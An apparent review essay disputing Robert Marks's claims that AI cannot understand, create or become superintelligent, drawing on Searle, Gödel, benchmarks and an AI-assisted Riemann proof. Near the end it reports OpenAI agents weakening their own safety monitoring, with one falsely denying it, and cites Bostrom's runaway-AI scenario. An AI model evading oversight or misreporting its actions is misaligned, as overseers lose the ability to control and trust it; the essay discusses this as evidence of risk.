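The usual objection, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and if anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and records. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that he would then be hosting a second process whose understanding he doesn't share, much as he is unaware of most of what his own brain does.

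This answer seems right. The man runs the system but cannot follow it, so his failure to understand is poor evidence about whether the system understands. But the systems reply shows only that Searle has not proved that the room lacks understanding, not that the room understands anything.

What the program imitates also matters, because some imitations are real examples of the thing imitated. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music. Simulated rain, by contrast, is not rain. Pain seems closer to rain, because acting hurt is different from being hurt. Understanding is harder to classify, because someone who can summarise a contract, spot its loopholes and answer questions about it has done most of what people ordinarily mean by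 understanding it. Marks's argument is therefore stronger for pain than for understanding.

A sympathetic review, The Federalist's *Why Artificial Intelligence Can Never Outpace Humans*, grants that programs are getting better at interpreting ambiguous language but says this proves only that they are getting better at mimicking understanding. If no performance, however good, counts as understanding, then a lack of understanding does not limit performance. A machine that understood nothing could still diagnose patients better than any doctor, so the Chinese room does not support Marks's prediction that AI will not replace doctors.

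Searle's own view also fits badly with the Center's. He thought brains produce minds through their biology, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He argued against the idea that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

Egnor, Gordon's interviewer, makes a related argument about meaning in *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work* (2020). He argues that every thought is about something, while patterns in a computer have meaning only because people program and use it. Shallit disputes this. In *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), written against the psychologist Robert Epstein, he imagines someone who hears about a newly invented flying machine and insists that it cannot fly because it has no feathers. Shallit is right to warn against treating a familiar feature of thinkers as a requirement for thought, but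 this doesn't answer Egnor, because meaning is a much more plausible requirement for thought than feathers are for flight.

Shallit's complaint about Marks appears to concern intelligent design instead. On his blog, Shallit (2023) says he asked for the calculation behind a claim, apparently one of Marks's, and got no reply in seven years.

### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas put forward a more direct mathematical argument that human minds are not computable, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Marks (2026) writes that his own arguments echo Penrose's and that the book influenced him greatly.

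The argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let F be a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it would also prove that such a proof exists, which amounts to denying G, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

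If a machine could prove exactly the mathematics that a human can, its theorems would form a system like F. According to Lucas and Penrose, the human can see that G is true, although the machine cannot prove it, so the machine doesn't match the human. In their podcast conversation, Marks and Holloway gave a short version of this argument, saying that minds can grasp truths that formal systems cannot prove, and so must exceed any algorithm.

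The standard answer is that the human has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the human has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to match her own reasoning, so she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and nobody can be sure of that. Marks gives a good example when he explains Russell's paradox, in which some obvious-looking assumptions about sets turned out to contradict one another. He concludes that naive intuition about sets cannot be trusted.

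Penrose replied that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and can see that their settled methods are sound. Critics answered that those methods might still amount to an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either mathematics is too big for the human mind or the mind is more than a machine, a remark Marks quotes at the head of his chapter on the theorem. Marks needs to rule out the first possibility, and the theorem doesn't do that.

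Even if the argument worked, it would not show that the mind is immaterial. Penrose looks for the non-computable element in quantum processes in the brain that present theories do not fully describe. If he is right, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics, though it would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

### Rapaport's challenge

Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* in 2022 as the "yes" side of a planned debate book. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist who contributed to *Minding the Brain* and helped devise the Lovelace test, was to write the "no" side. Rapaport defines AI as the branch of computer science that investigates how far cognition is computable. He argues that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Experts accept Turing's proof about halting,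 but no proof about cognition has won similar acceptance. He concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail to match human intelligence.

This conclusion is enough to answer Marks's claim that mathematics sets a limit. But Rapaport doesn't say that AI will succeed, and the lack of an accepted disproof is not evidence that cognition is computable. Rapaport (2023) later gave a similar reply to another book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. He argues that they show only that a perfect model of the human brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and he adds that AI may not need one.

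His challenge is weaker against the Chinese room argument. Searle claims that understanding is more than computing the right outputs, a claim no one could prove by the method Turing used for the halting problem. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept that every human ability is computable and still deny that a computer would understand anything.

### Ewert against Marks and Holloway

Ewert takes roughly that position in his chapter of *Minding the Brain*. He agrees with Marks that conscious experience is not an algorithm, but argues that human problem-solving could be a very sophisticated one. He says any question of the sort people reason about, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, can be turned into a question about whether some program halts. People can answer many of these questions but not all, so he calls humans "partial halting detectors".

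An algorithm would have the same kind of limit. Ewert's example is the busy beaver game, in which programmers look for the largest number a program of a given length can produce before it stops. They have found the answer for very short programs but get stuck on longer ones, as he would expect of an algorithm reaching its limits. This example is a better use of Turing's theorem than Marks's, because it concerns the same kind of task as the theorem. Ewert also thinks people who call the mind non-algorithmic tend to compare it with existing programs, when they should compare it with every possible program.

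Ewert then adds his own conclusion that an algorithm can only construct algorithms less sophisticated than itself. He reasons that a builder has to know that each improvement is correct, and a builder who could know that would already be as intelligent as the thing it was building. He infers that people cannot build anything more intelligent than they are, that unguided evolution did not produce the human mind, and that whatever ultimately designed the mind was not an algorithm.

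But a builder can make an improvement without being able to prove that it is one. Suppose a tester never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. It can be used, as in Turing's proof, to build a program that does the opposite of whatever the tester predicts. When that program is run on itself, any answer from the tester would be wrong, so the tester gives none and the program waits forever. The correct answer is therefore "loops". A simple program can add that answer to the tester, which produces a better tester. Ewert himself says that any partial tester can be extended to cover more cases.

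The excerpt of Marks and Holloway's chapter that appears in Mind Matters' *Programmers* (2024) argues from probability, not from Turing, although the chapter's title includes "does not compute." They calculate that chance could not produce a meaningful phrase a few hundred letters long, even if any string of dictionary words counted as meaningful and the whole universe were used to make attempts. They conclude that a brain produced by evolutionary chance could not be creative, and that an external source must have made it.

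Natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, so evolution does not work by drawing whole sentences at random. Marks and Holloway appeal to "conservation of information", the principle that a search does no better than chance unless something outside it supplies information about the target. Such results usually average over all possible searches, but living things face only those that the actual world presents. Even if the calculation ruled out evolution, it would be about where the brain came from, not how it works. A brain that God designed could still run an algorithm, as Ewert thinks it does.

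## Creativity, understanding and superintelligence: the claims set against recent AI

Turing's theorem does not limit machines in the way Robert Marks argues, but he also makes claims that anyone can check against what AI systems do. In *Non-Computable You* he says that no AI has passed a fair test of creativity, that AI fails when the rules of a task change, and that it lacks common sense. He and William Dembski also dismiss superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks. The book came out in June 2022, and some of these claims have held up much better than others.

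### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that a planned calculating machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci named their test of machine creativity after her. In Marks's wording, a program passes if it does something that neither its programmer nor an expert in computer code can explain. He prefers this to Turing's test, which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human in a typed conversation, because programmers can cheat. The makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman presented it as a Ukrainian teenager, which excused its poor English and silly answers, and it reportedly fooled a third of its questioners.

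The difficulty with the Lovelace test is that "explain" could mean knowing how engineers built and trained the program or tracing how the program arrived at one particular output. Engineers can nearly always do the first, but they can rarely do the second for a large neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers.

Marks's verdict on AlphaGo depends on the looser meaning. AlphaGo is the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in that match it played a move that experts called ingenious and unlike anything a person would play. Marks accepts that the programmers probably didn't anticipate the move. He still concludes that AlphaGo fails the test, because they trained it to play Go and it played Go. But this explains only why AlphaGo was playing Go, not why it chose that move. If such an explanation is enough, no trained program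 can pass, since its makers always know what they trained it for.

On the stricter meaning, the test is too easy. Nobody thinks a chatbot is being creative when it picks one word over a synonym, even though nobody can fully trace why it did. A program would also stop counting as creative as soon as researchers learned to trace its workings, yet people don't think less of a composer when a biographer works out where a melody came from. On either meaning, the test depends more on what the makers know than on what the program can do.

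Marks also offers a clearer criterion, which anyone can check without settling what counts as an explanation. He says AlphaGo would pass if it performed a task its makers hadn't programmed it to do, such as beating all comers at the simple board game Parcheesi.

### New games and changed rules

Marks expects AI to fail at this for an engineering reason. He calls data "forecast ergodic" if past values help to predict future ones. Electricity demand mostly fits this definition, so a neural network can forecast Tuesday's demand from Monday's use and the weather forecast. Past coin flips don't help to predict the next one. A program can learn Go by playing it over and over because the rules stay the same. Marks points out that a program trained on ordinary checkers would do badly at "give-away", a version in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins.

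He concludes that AI cannot master a game whose rules change unpredictably. In his view, reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward, cannot "think on its feet". He expects it to fail for the same reason on the battlefield and in running a company, where people have to make decisions in situations nobody has considered before.

This is right about a program that learns one game and then stops learning. But unpredictable changes are a problem for people too. The young Marks could play give-away without having forecast the change, because he knew the new rule and could work out a strategy for it. If the rules had changed at random after every move and nobody had told him, he couldn't have mastered the game either. The relevant test is whether a program can work out an unfamiliar game as it plays.

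ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly that ability, using games the player hasn't seen before. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Marks could fairly have cited those results in his favour. By November the foundation had verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

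This is strong evidence against the idea that an AI can play only the game it was built for. It is weaker evidence against Marks's exact wording, because starting a new game is different from having the rules of a familiar one change halfway through. Astra also did worse than people on the standard setup. Its perfect score came on an adapted setup, and whoever adapted it may deserve some of the credit.

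Even so, a general-purpose model that works out unfamiliar games nearly meets the Parcheesi criterion. Marks could reply that Astra only did what OpenAI trained it to do, which was to solve unfamiliar problems. But then no general-purpose system could meet his criterion, because every task would count as part of its training.

### Common sense

Marks is more cautious about common sense. He says it "may be algorithmic" and that AI may someday simulate it. He claims that AI had a long way to go, and that a machine with common sense would still not understand why its decisions made sense.

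His main examples are Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that people interpret using what they know about the world. If someone can't cut down a tree with an axe because "it is too small", "it" means the axe, but if "it is too thick", "it" means the tree. Marks reports that programs entered in a contest on these sentences scored only a little above 50%, hardly better than guessing.

He adds that later systems scored above 90% on standard sets, but cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on why that may be less impressive than it sounds. A program trained on a lot of English text will have picked up the association between "sports car" and "fast". It can then identify which vehicle was going faster when a sports car passed a mail truck, without any concept of overtaking.

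Kelly and colleagues at Google published a broader test in *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

The close variants help test Mitchell's worry, because a shortcut that depends on particular words should fail when the words change. Part of the drop would happen even without such a shortcut, since a model that errs at random on 3% of tries will get three in a row right only about 91% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the remaining errors are not the kind that Winograd schemas test for.

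The claim that AI has no common sense is therefore out of date as a description of what the best models can do, although they are less reliable than their headline scores suggest. Marks also claims that they understand nothing. No score can refute that claim, because it rests on the Chinese room argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Marks lists the hypothesis among the open problems that a halting tester would settle if one could exist. He doesn't say that a machine could never prove it, but it is a good test of creativity because mathematicians had said in advance that a proof would take new ideas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao saying in March that a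 proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt, reported in August, failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

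On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

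Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's announcement, which gives some idea of who contributed what. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His example concerns an argument that the mathematician Stepanov had used on a related version of the hypothesis. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, but multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts to imitate it. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

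*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's famous move. Marks could dismiss both in the same way, by saying that Anthropic trained Claude to do mathematics and it did mathematics. He also has two replies that are more specific.

One argument is that the creativity belongs to people. Marks credits a program's surprising results to the programmer who chose the set of solutions for it to search. Alpöge's help certainly mattered. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results show that AI can find new mathematics with far less help than Alpöge gave. Alpöge was also guiding Claude, not listing possible proofs for it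 to try, and neither he nor Claude's programmers had a proof to put on such a list.

Marks also believes that God made people, so he can't hold that a maker deserves all the credit for what his creations do. He would presumably answer that people, unlike programs, are not algorithms. His argument would then depend on that claim, and the point about credit would add nothing.

The other reply is that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic because they proceed step by step from axioms, as Marks says early in the book. A machine that finds a proof has therefore stayed within the limits he sets for machines. This reply is consistent, but it makes his claim about creativity much weaker. People usually call finding a proof creative, even though checking one is routine. If finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes no creativity, then neither does some of the hardest intellectual work in the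 world, and a lack of creativity can no longer be used to predict what machines will fail to do.

Marks's side could borrow a defence from two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede, who argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight and understanding. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians can't yet follow the AI's Riemann proof. Alpöge said that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, after first claiming as a joke that it ran to over 250,000.

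The complaint that nobody has learned much from the proof so far is fair, but it concerns the proof's readers, not Claude's abilities. If someone explains the proof clearly next year, it will meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard without Claude having done anything more.

Others have looked for creativity in asking questions. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls a fellow researcher telling him, less than a week after the news, that AI can't be creative because no AI has posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Posing problems is a different skill from solving them, so it is reasonable to ask separately whether AI can do it. But hardly any human has posed a question as good as Riemann's either, so that ability can't be what sets people in general apart from machines.

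If every AI success shows only that the task was algorithmic after all, it is hard to see what result could count against Marks's claim. The Parcheesi criterion would allow such a result if he accepts a general-purpose model's success at an unfamiliar game as a pass. Otherwise his claim is compatible with anything a machine might do, so nobody can use it to predict what AI will be unable to do.

### Superintelligence

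Marks says that AI's failure to pass the Lovelace test "alone nixes" the possibility of superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence often imagine software that writes better software, which then writes even better software. Marks thinks this would take creativity, which he considers non-computable. For the same reason, he dismisses the fear that people will end up as the pets or slaves of such a system.

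But a program can find better designs without doing anything Marks would call creative, as his own work shows. Under contract to the US Office of Naval Research, he and Ben Thompson simulated a swarm of "dweebs" chased by "bullies" that killed any they caught. They had a program search thousands of possible rules for the ones that kept the swarm alive longest. Under the rules it found, a single dweeb led all the bullies around the room while the other dweebs huddled in a corner. The strategy worked and surprised Marks, but he doesn't credit the program with creativity. He therefore needs another reason to think that such uncreative searches could never improve AI software.

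Dembski approaches the subject through religion, although he describes his essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction* as principally philosophical and scientific. His argument about idolatry goes roughly as follows:

1. An idol is a lesser thing that people revere in place of a greater one.
2. People are greater than the technology they create.
3. Those who look forward to AGI revere it as something greater than people.
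4. So AGI is an idol and, like every idol, a fraud.

Some enthusiasts do talk this way. Dembski cites a report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", and Marks describes a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship an AI. But people have also worshipped the sun, which is real and can harm them, so reverence for something doesn't settle whether it is real or dangerous. Dembski partly accepts this, since he says the idol's power comes from the belief that AGI is attainable, whether or not it is. He argues separately that AGI is unattainable because the mind is not a mechanical device and AI cannot bootstrap itself to full human functioning.

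Premise 2 also concerns what Dembski calls "order of being", not performance. Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine that may have been better than him at some arithmetic, and Dembski rightly says that this didn't make it a higher being than Pascal. A machine could beat people at every task and still rank below them in this sense, so his ranking is no reason to worry less about what the machine might do.

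### Danger without experience

Dembski says that Elon Musk's fear of AGI "loses some urgency" because AGI doesn't appear imminent. He reasons that recent advances have each been confined to one domain, such as text generation or game playing. That claim is harder to make now that general-purpose models score well on unfamiliar games. Predictions about timing have also been poor. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035, according to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

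Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon. Williams takes the possibility seriously but says Yudkowsky could be totally wrong, because the skill may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof doesn't show which of them is right.

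Neither of them needs to assume that an AI feels anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped prove it without doing anything like that, so the task itself doesn't require a catastrophe. Bostrom was worried about a far more capable system that pursues a goal by any available means. Such a system would have to plan and act effectively, but it wouldn't have to be conscious, understand anything in Searle's sense, or be creative in Marks's, so the argument for danger holds even if Marks is right about lemons and broken wrists.

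There is already evidence, on a much smaller scale, of AI systems doing things nobody asked them to do. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News) reports two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October 2026. In both, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied what it had done.

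OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. On the strict reading of the Lovelace test, the lack of an explanation would count towards a pass, but it is a better reason to worry about a system than to admire its creativity. The two cases show that an agent can work against its makers' wishes whether or not it has any inner life, though not that AI is about to escape human control.

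Marks accepts that AI can be dangerous, mainly because of what people will do with it. He objects to governments collecting data on their citizens and warns that they could use it against political opponents, citing China's use of face recognition to monitor people. A professor in Singapore told him that living there was like driving with a police car behind you, even when you have done nothing wrong. He also worries about criminals attacking power grids, and about companies taking control of people's homes, as when energy providers remotely adjusted Texans' thermostats in the summer of 2021. He welcomes some public uses of AI, such as the tornado warnings on his phone.

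These dangers are real, and none of them depends on whether machines can think. Marks compares AI to a toddler running around a room full of valuable vases and says it needs human supervision wherever possible. Many people who fear superintelligence recommend something similar. The monitoring that OpenAI's agents weakened was this kind of supervision.
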